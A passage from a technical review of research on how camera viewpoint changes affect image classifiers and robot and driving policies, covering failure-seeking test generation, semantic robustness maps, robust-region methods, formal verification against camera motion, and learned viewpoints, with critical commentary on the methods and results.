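These changes could move the camera to twice its original distance or swing it around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees. Some models also have a second camera on the robot's wrist, which stays in place when the main one moves. One model, OpenVLA-OFT, completed 59.7% of the moved-camera tasks with its wrist camera, while a version without one completed 16.8%. The wrist camera also helps explain why changes in lighting had so little effect. With the main camera blacked out, three models still completed 43% to 67% of their tasks.

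LIBERO-Plus also provides some of the best evidence for SADA's explanation about training. After further training on more than 20,000 successful runs with varied scenes, a version of OpenVLA-OFT completed 92.8% of the moved-camera tasks, up from 55.6%. The training helped less when the arm started from new positions, where success rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

A policy can score well overall and still fail often when the camera moves. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a robot policy that completed 87.8% of LIBERO-Plus tasks overall but 60.9% of those with a moved camera. The policy in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) ranked fourth of fourteen overall but completed only 9.8% of tasks with a moved camera.

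Neither VR-Drive nor LIBERO-Plus cites SADA, so they seem to have reached the same finding independently. Cho and colleagues believe VR-Drive is the first study of camera viewpoint changes in end-to-end driving, but SADA had tested camera height and pitch on an end-to-end driving policy years earlier. That policy came from a paper by Codevilla and colleagues, which VR-Drive cites. VR-Drive adds a remedy and gives a measured size for each camera change.

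### The drone and the race track

The drone experiment varies the course instead of the camera. In Sim4CV, a simulator from the KAUST team, three to five anchor points define a smooth curve, and the program spaces gates evenly along it. A network turns the drone's camera images into target points, and a conventional controller steers towards them. If the drone takes more than ten seconds to reach a gate, the program returns it to the previous gate. Q is the share of gates passed, and ε is 0.7.

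| Method | 3 points: AFR (spread) | 4 points: AFR (spread) | 5 points: AFR (spread) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random settings | 22% (0.602) | 30% (0.550) | 16% (0.552) |
| Gaussian process regression | 74% (0.486) | 94% (0.492) | 44% (0.486) |
| BBGAN | 42% (0.161) | 94% (0.134) | 86% (0.202) |
| BBGAN with boosting | 86% (0.084) | 98% (0.030) | 92% (0.003) |

BBGAN has a clear lead in AFR on tracks with five points (ten coordinates), which is the best support for the claim that it handles a growing number of parameters better than the other methods. However, the boosted version's spread was only 0.003, so its tracks were almost identical. A developer could get a similar result without a generator by reflying the worst of the 1,000 random tracks. BBGAN without boosting is more useful here because it reached an AFR of 86% with a spread of 0.202.

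### When a failed test is the test's fault

The drone failed on tracks with very sharp turns. Tracks with only three anchor points can hardly have such turns, so on these BBGAN crowded the gates together, which made the drone more likely to hit them. Hamdi and colleagues treat both as failures of the agent, but some of these tracks may have been too hard for any pilot to fly, in which case we can't learn anything about the drone's network from its failure on them.

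If a skilled human, or a controller that knows the exact position of every gate, can fly a track under the same rules, then the agent's failure on it reveals a flaw in the agent. The paper reports no such comparison. SADA's way of choosing training data makes this omission more serious, because impossible tracks get the lowest scores and so are the most likely to enter the induced set. The problem is smaller in the driving experiment, because a person could probably steer using a camera mounted slightly too low, though not one pointed at the sky.

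Researchers who generate dangerous traffic for self-driving cars have started to build this check into their methods. In *SaFeR* (2026), a model trained to imitate normal traffic generates likely next moves for another road user, and the method favours the more dangerous ones. A second component, trained on recorded data, estimates whether the car under test could still avoid a crash, and the method rules out moves that would make one inevitable. The scenes should therefore be difficult but solvable, as long as that estimate is accurate.

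*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) likewise counts a scene as valid only if a separate check finds the collision avoidable. It also describes other solutions, such as calculating a safe path through the scene or comparing the car with a reference driver to decide who was at fault. Most of the methods it reviews make one other road user the attacker, whereas SADA fixes the scene before the drive begins. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) is closer to SADA because it looks for danger in the starting scene rather than in other drivers' behaviour.

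Developers can also use solvable scenes for training. In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) turn ordinary recorded drives into realistic near-collisions and pair each one with an example of how to avoid the crash. Training on these scenes improved the planning of two driving networks in critical situations. One of them, UniAD, planned much better paths on recorded scenes but improved only modestly when driving in simulation.

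## Image classifiers as the camera circles an object

The classifier InceptionV3 recognises a rendered teapot with almost 100% confidence from one angle, but its confidence falls to almost zero when the camera moves slightly around the pot. Hamdi and Ghanem begin their paper with this example. They rendered the teapot from 180 positions spaced two degrees apart on a circle. Researchers in their lab recognised it from every angle, apparently in an informal check. The paper won the best-paper award at a workshop on adversarial robustness at the 2020 European Conference on Computer Vision.

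While SADA looks only for failures, the second paper also charts where a classifier succeeds, using the function

f(u) = C_z(R(S_z, u))

Here u is the pair of camera angles, azimuth around the object and elevation above the horizontal. S_z is a 3D shape of class z, R is the renderer that turns it into a picture, and C_z is the classifier's softmax value for the right label. The shape and label stay fixed, so f(u) is the classifier's confidence in the right label, from 0 to 1, as the camera moves. Unlike SADA's simulators, the renderer is differentiable, so the gradient of f can also be computed.

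### Maps and traps

Hamdi and Ghanem took 100 shapes from ShapeNet, a public library of 3D models, ten from each of ten classes: aeroplane, bathtub, bench, bottle, chair, cup, piano, rifle, toilet and vase. They tested AlexNet, VGG-11, ResNet50 and InceptionV3, all trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. The camera went all the way around each shape, at elevations from −10 to 90 degrees, in steps of three degrees, which gave about 4,000 views per shape and 1.6 million evaluations in total. Plotting f(u) over the two angles gives a network semantic map.

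Some maps contain semantic traps, which are pockets of failure surrounded by views the classifier gets right with high confidence. They are dangerous because a tester who tries a few views around a trap will find nothing wrong. InceptionV3 had the clearest traps, especially on complicated shapes such as chairs. Hamdi and Ghanem conclude that more confident networks tend to have more traps, but they base this on comparing the maps of four networks by eye.

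They also averaged the maps of different networks over the ten shapes in a class. Some holes remained, and since all four networks had been trained on ImageNet, Hamdi and Ghanem suggest that it contains few photographs from those angles. This is plausible, but the networks could also share a hole because the view is uninformative. A cup seen from directly above looks like little more than a circle, however many photographs of cups a network was trained on. Counting the viewpoints in ImageNet would help separate these explanations, as would adding the missing views to the training data and checking whether the holes close. Hamdi and Ghanem propose training on the weak regions but did not try it.

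### Growing a box from one point

A complete map becomes impractical with more parameters. Eight parameters with 180 values each would require 180⁸ pictures, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁸, which would take roughly 35,000 years at a million pictures a second.

Random sampling avoids this problem if the tester only wants to know how often the classifier fails. A thousand random views give the failure rate to within about three percentage points, whether the scene has two parameters or eight. Alcorn and colleagues' result for Inception-v3 is an estimate of this kind. Such an estimate does not show where the good regions are, which is what Hamdi and Ghanem wanted to find.

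Their method starts from one setting and grows a box around it. They define a robust region as a box that contains the starting point and in which the average confidence is high and its variance low. With one parameter, the box is just an interval from a to b. The obvious goal is to make the area under the confidence curve as large as possible, but since confidence never falls below zero, the interval could then grow forever. The "naive" method therefore adds a penalty for width:

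L = −∫ₐᵇ f(u) du + (λ/2)(b − a)²

Each step moves both ends in the direction that lowers L, with η setting the step size:

a ← a − η[f(a) − λ(b − a)]
b ← b + η[f(b) − λ(b − a)]

An end moves outward as long as the confidence there is greater than λ times the width. The paper sets λ to 0.1, so even with a confidence of 1 everywhere, the interval stops growing at a width of 10 units. This helps explain why the naive method usually finds the smallest regions. (Anyone implementing it should note that the paper's general formula for n parameters reverses the sign of the penalty, which would push the box outward. The versions for one and two parameters are correct.)

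The black-box outer–inner method compares the interval with a slightly larger one, from A to B:

A = a − (α/2)(b − a),  B = b + (α/2)(b − a)

L = ∫_A^B f(u) du − 2∫ₐᵇ f(u) du

This L is the area in the two outer margins minus the area inside, so it is low when confidence is high within the interval and low just beyond it. The updates are:

a ← a − η[2f(a) − (1 + α/2)f(A) − (α/2)f(B)]
b ← b + η[2f(b) − (1 + α/2)f(B) − (α/2)f(A)]

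An example shows how permissive this rule is. Suppose α is 0.05, as in the paper, the confidence at the far edge A is 1, and the score is flat around b, so that f(b) and f(B) have the same value c. The upper end stops when

2c = 1.025c + 0.025

which gives c ≈ 0.026. The end would keep moving across a flat stretch where the confidence was 0.2, even though a wrong label could have a confidence of up to 0.8 there. The limits on average confidence and variance in the definition of a robust region do not appear in the update at all.

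The white-box version also uses the slope of the confidence at the edges. An edge moves outward faster if confidence is falling beyond it, and more slowly if confidence is rising. A factor β sets how much the slope counts. The paper uses 0.0009, which makes the rule almost the same as maximising the area with no penalty, and Hamdi and Ghanem prove that maximising the area this way can make the interval grow without limit. In the example above, the edge would stop at a confidence of about 0.0005. In practice it would become very slow before then, because its steps shrink as the confidence at the edge falls.

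### What the box costs and what it misses

With n parameters, the box has 2ⁿ corners. The methods approximate the area under the curve from the classifier's confidence at these corners, and the black-box version also uses the corners of the outer box. The table shows how many evaluations one box requires over the paper's 800 steps.

| Method | Two parameters | Eight parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Complete grid | about 4,000 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ |
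| Naive box | 3,200 | 204,800 |
| Black-box outer–inner box | 6,400 | 409,600 |

The white-box version takes as many evaluations as the naive one, plus the same number of gradient calculations. The amount of computation still at least doubles with each added parameter, but with eight parameters it is far less than a grid requires.

However, the paper's experiments varied only one or two parameters. With two, growing a single black-box region takes more evaluations than computing the complete map. Hamdi and Ghanem grew regions from four starting points with all three methods, which takes 51,200 evaluations per shape and network, about 13 times as many as the map. They already had the maps and could have measured the reliable area directly from them.

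Because the method uses only the corners, the box it reports as robust can also contain a trap, a pocket of failure like those in the maps. With one parameter, a moving end has to cross any trap in its way, but with two, the corners travel outward from the starting point and the method never samples a trap that lies between their paths.

### Does a more accurate classifier have larger robust regions?

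To compare networks, Hamdi and Ghanem define the semantic robustness volume ratio (SRVR):

SRVR = average volume of the regions found / volume of the whole parameter space

They averaged the results of the three methods over all the shapes and starting points. The table lists SRVR alongside the top-1 error, the share of ImageNet test photographs for which a network's first choice is wrong.

| Network | SRVR | Top-1 error |
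|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 8.87% | 43.45% |
| VGG-11 | 9.72% | 30.98% |
| ResNet50 | 16.79% | 23.85% |
| InceptionV3 | 7.92% | 22.55% |

InceptionV3 makes the fewest errors on photographs but has the smallest robust regions, less than half the size of ResNet50's. Hamdi and Ghanem conclude from this that semantic robustness does not necessarily depend on accuracy and should be measured separately.

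The evidence for this depends on a single network. Among the other three, SRVR rises as the error falls. The choice of shapes may also have favoured ResNet50, because Hamdi and Ghanem accepted a shape only if ResNet's average confidence over the space reached 0.1. This rule would exclude a chair that InceptionV3 recognised but ResNet50 did not, and there was no equivalent requirement for InceptionV3. They also replaced four shapes that were difficult to render. They warn that the absolute value of SRVR depends on the chosen shapes and parameters, and say that the comparison between networks is what matters, but selecting shapes with one of those networks biases the comparison. Repeating the test with shapes chosen by InceptionV3, or without using any network to select them, would show how much of the gap remains.

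SRVR depends on where the good views lie as well as how many there are. Suppose a classifier succeeds everywhere except in a thin strip that divides the space into two equal halves. A region that stops at the strip can cover at most half the space, so the SRVR cannot exceed 50%, even though the classifier almost never fails. InceptionV3 may score so low because its traps stop otherwise good regions from growing. The four fixed starting points add uncertainty, since a point inside a trap yields almost no region. The paper gives no margin of error for SRVR, so the small differences between AlexNet, VGG-11 and InceptionV3 may not be meaningful.

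### From maps to proofs

Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, cite Hamdi and Ghanem's maps and note that using them for verification was beyond that paper's scope. They explain that no grid of tests can prove a classifier safe. Even if an attacker tried a million rotations of a picture between 0 and 90 degrees without success, the classifier might still fail at an angle between two of them.

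A verifier avoids this gap by calculating limits on the network's scores for a whole range of inputs. If the right label's score stays above every other score throughout the range, no input there can change the answer. Earlier verifiers handled small independent changes to each pixel. Mohapatra and colleagues added layers in front of the network that compute the altered picture from a single number, such as the angle of rotation, so the verifier has one uncertain input instead of thousands.

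Rotation changes pixel values so irregularly that a single pass certified only 0.008 degrees of rotation for a network that classifies small photographs. Mohapatra and colleagues therefore checked half a degree at a time, divided into 100 parts. The table shows averages over 200 test images, with a random wrong label as the target.

| Images | Type of network | Certified rotation | Smallest rotation that a grid attack found |
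|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | fully connected | 46.2° | 51.4° |
| Traffic signs | fully connected | 31.5° | 33.4° |
| Small photographs | convolutional | 10.7° | 30.8° |

The true limit lies between the values in the last two columns. The gap between them is small for digits and traffic signs, but 20 degrees for photographs. These networks were also far smaller than the ones Hamdi and Ghanem mapped.

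A camera that moves around an object brings new surfaces into view, whereas rotating a picture mostly rearranges what is already in it. A proof of robustness to camera movement therefore needs information about the scene. *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing* (2023) presents a way to certify any image classifier by smoothing its answers over camera movements. In *Pixel-Wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness Against Camera Motion Perturbations*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) reduced the work, reaching a certified accuracy of about 80% with only 30% of the projected images. Their method requires a 3D point cloud of the scene.

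Guarantees that hold only with high probability can occasionally certify a classifier that fails. *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* argues that such guarantees are therefore unsuitable for safety-critical uses, and proposes a deterministic method. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) addresses the rendering step by calculating upper and lower limits for every picture that a continuous range of camera positions can produce. It works on Gaussian splats, the kind of 3D model VR-Drive uses to simulate a moved camera.

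Flat scenes are easier, because a moved camera reveals no hidden surfaces. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, use this to certify classifiers of objects such as road signs and runways. A 3 × 3 matrix H gives the new position of every point in the picture:

H = K(R − t nᵀ/d)K⁻¹

R is the camera's rotation, t is its change of position, n is the direction the flat surface faces, d is the distance to that surface, and K describes the lens. Durand and colleagues sample each pixel's value at several camera positions and calculate the fastest it can change between them. Unlike a plain grid of samples, this bound limits the pixel's value at every position in between. A verifier then checks the network on all pictures within those limits.

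Such methods can certify little so far. For a classifier that a pilot uses to check whether the runway is visible, Durand and colleagues certified 16% of test images against camera shifts of 10 centimetres and 1% against rotations of one degree. With handwritten digits, they certified 76% of images when the camera turned sideways by up to one degree, 25% at five degrees and none at ten. They certified no traffic-sign images, whether the camera turned by up to five degrees or moved by up to a metre. A missing certificate does not prove that the classifier fails, because the limits on the pixels allow some pictures that no camera could take, and 178 of the traffic-sign checks ran out of time. Hamdi and Ghanem's boxes can span far more of the parameter space because they carry no guarantee about the points inside them.

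*Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) extends verification work on camera changes from image labels to the actions that a robot's control policy chooses.

### Choosing viewpoints that help

If some views make an object hard to recognise, others should make it easier. In *MVTN*, Hamdi, Giancola and Ghanem (2020) trained a network to find the easier views. The Multi-View Transformation Network (MVTN) is for recognising 3D models, which a program can render from any angle. Earlier systems placed their cameras in the same ring or sphere around every object. MVTN takes 2,048 points from the object's surface and chooses camera angles for that shape.

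The angle-choosing network G and the classifier C train together, adjusting their weights θ_G and θ_C to minimise

Σₙ L(C(R(Sₙ, uₙ)), yₙ),  where uₙ = u_bound · tanh(G(Sₙ))

Sₙ is a shape, yₙ is its label, and L is the classification error. The tanh function keeps the angles within the permitted range. Because the renderer R is differentiable, training can trace the error back through the pictures to the camera angles and shift the cameras towards more useful views. The earlier work on semantic maps used the same kind of renderer to measure robustness.

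On ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 objects in 40 classes, learned viewpoints improved all three classifiers that used 12 views:

| Classifier | Fixed views | Learned views |
|---|---|---|
| MVCNN | 90.4% | 92.6% |
| RotationNet | 91.6% | 93.2% |
| ViewGCN | 93.0% | 93.8% |

The gain shrinks as the classifier gets better. Picture quality seems to matter more for ViewGCN, which scored 97.6% with 20 fixed views from a more advanced, non-differentiable renderer and 93.3% with 20 from MVTN's renderer. On the hardest version of ScanObjectNN, a set of real 3D scans with background and missing parts, MVTN reached 82.8%, compared with 80.2% for the best earlier method.

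Hamdi and colleagues also report that MVTN withstands rotation and missing parts. When they turned objects by random angles around the vertical axis, MVTN's accuracy fell only from 91.7% to 91.2%, while PointNet, which works directly on 3D points, fell from 88.7% to 38.6%. With half of each object cut away, MVTN scored 67.1% and PointNet 53.5%. Neither comparison includes the same classifier with fixed cameras. A ring of 12 cameras captures almost the same set of pictures however an object turns on its base, so much of the resistance to rotation may come from the ring and not from the learned angles.
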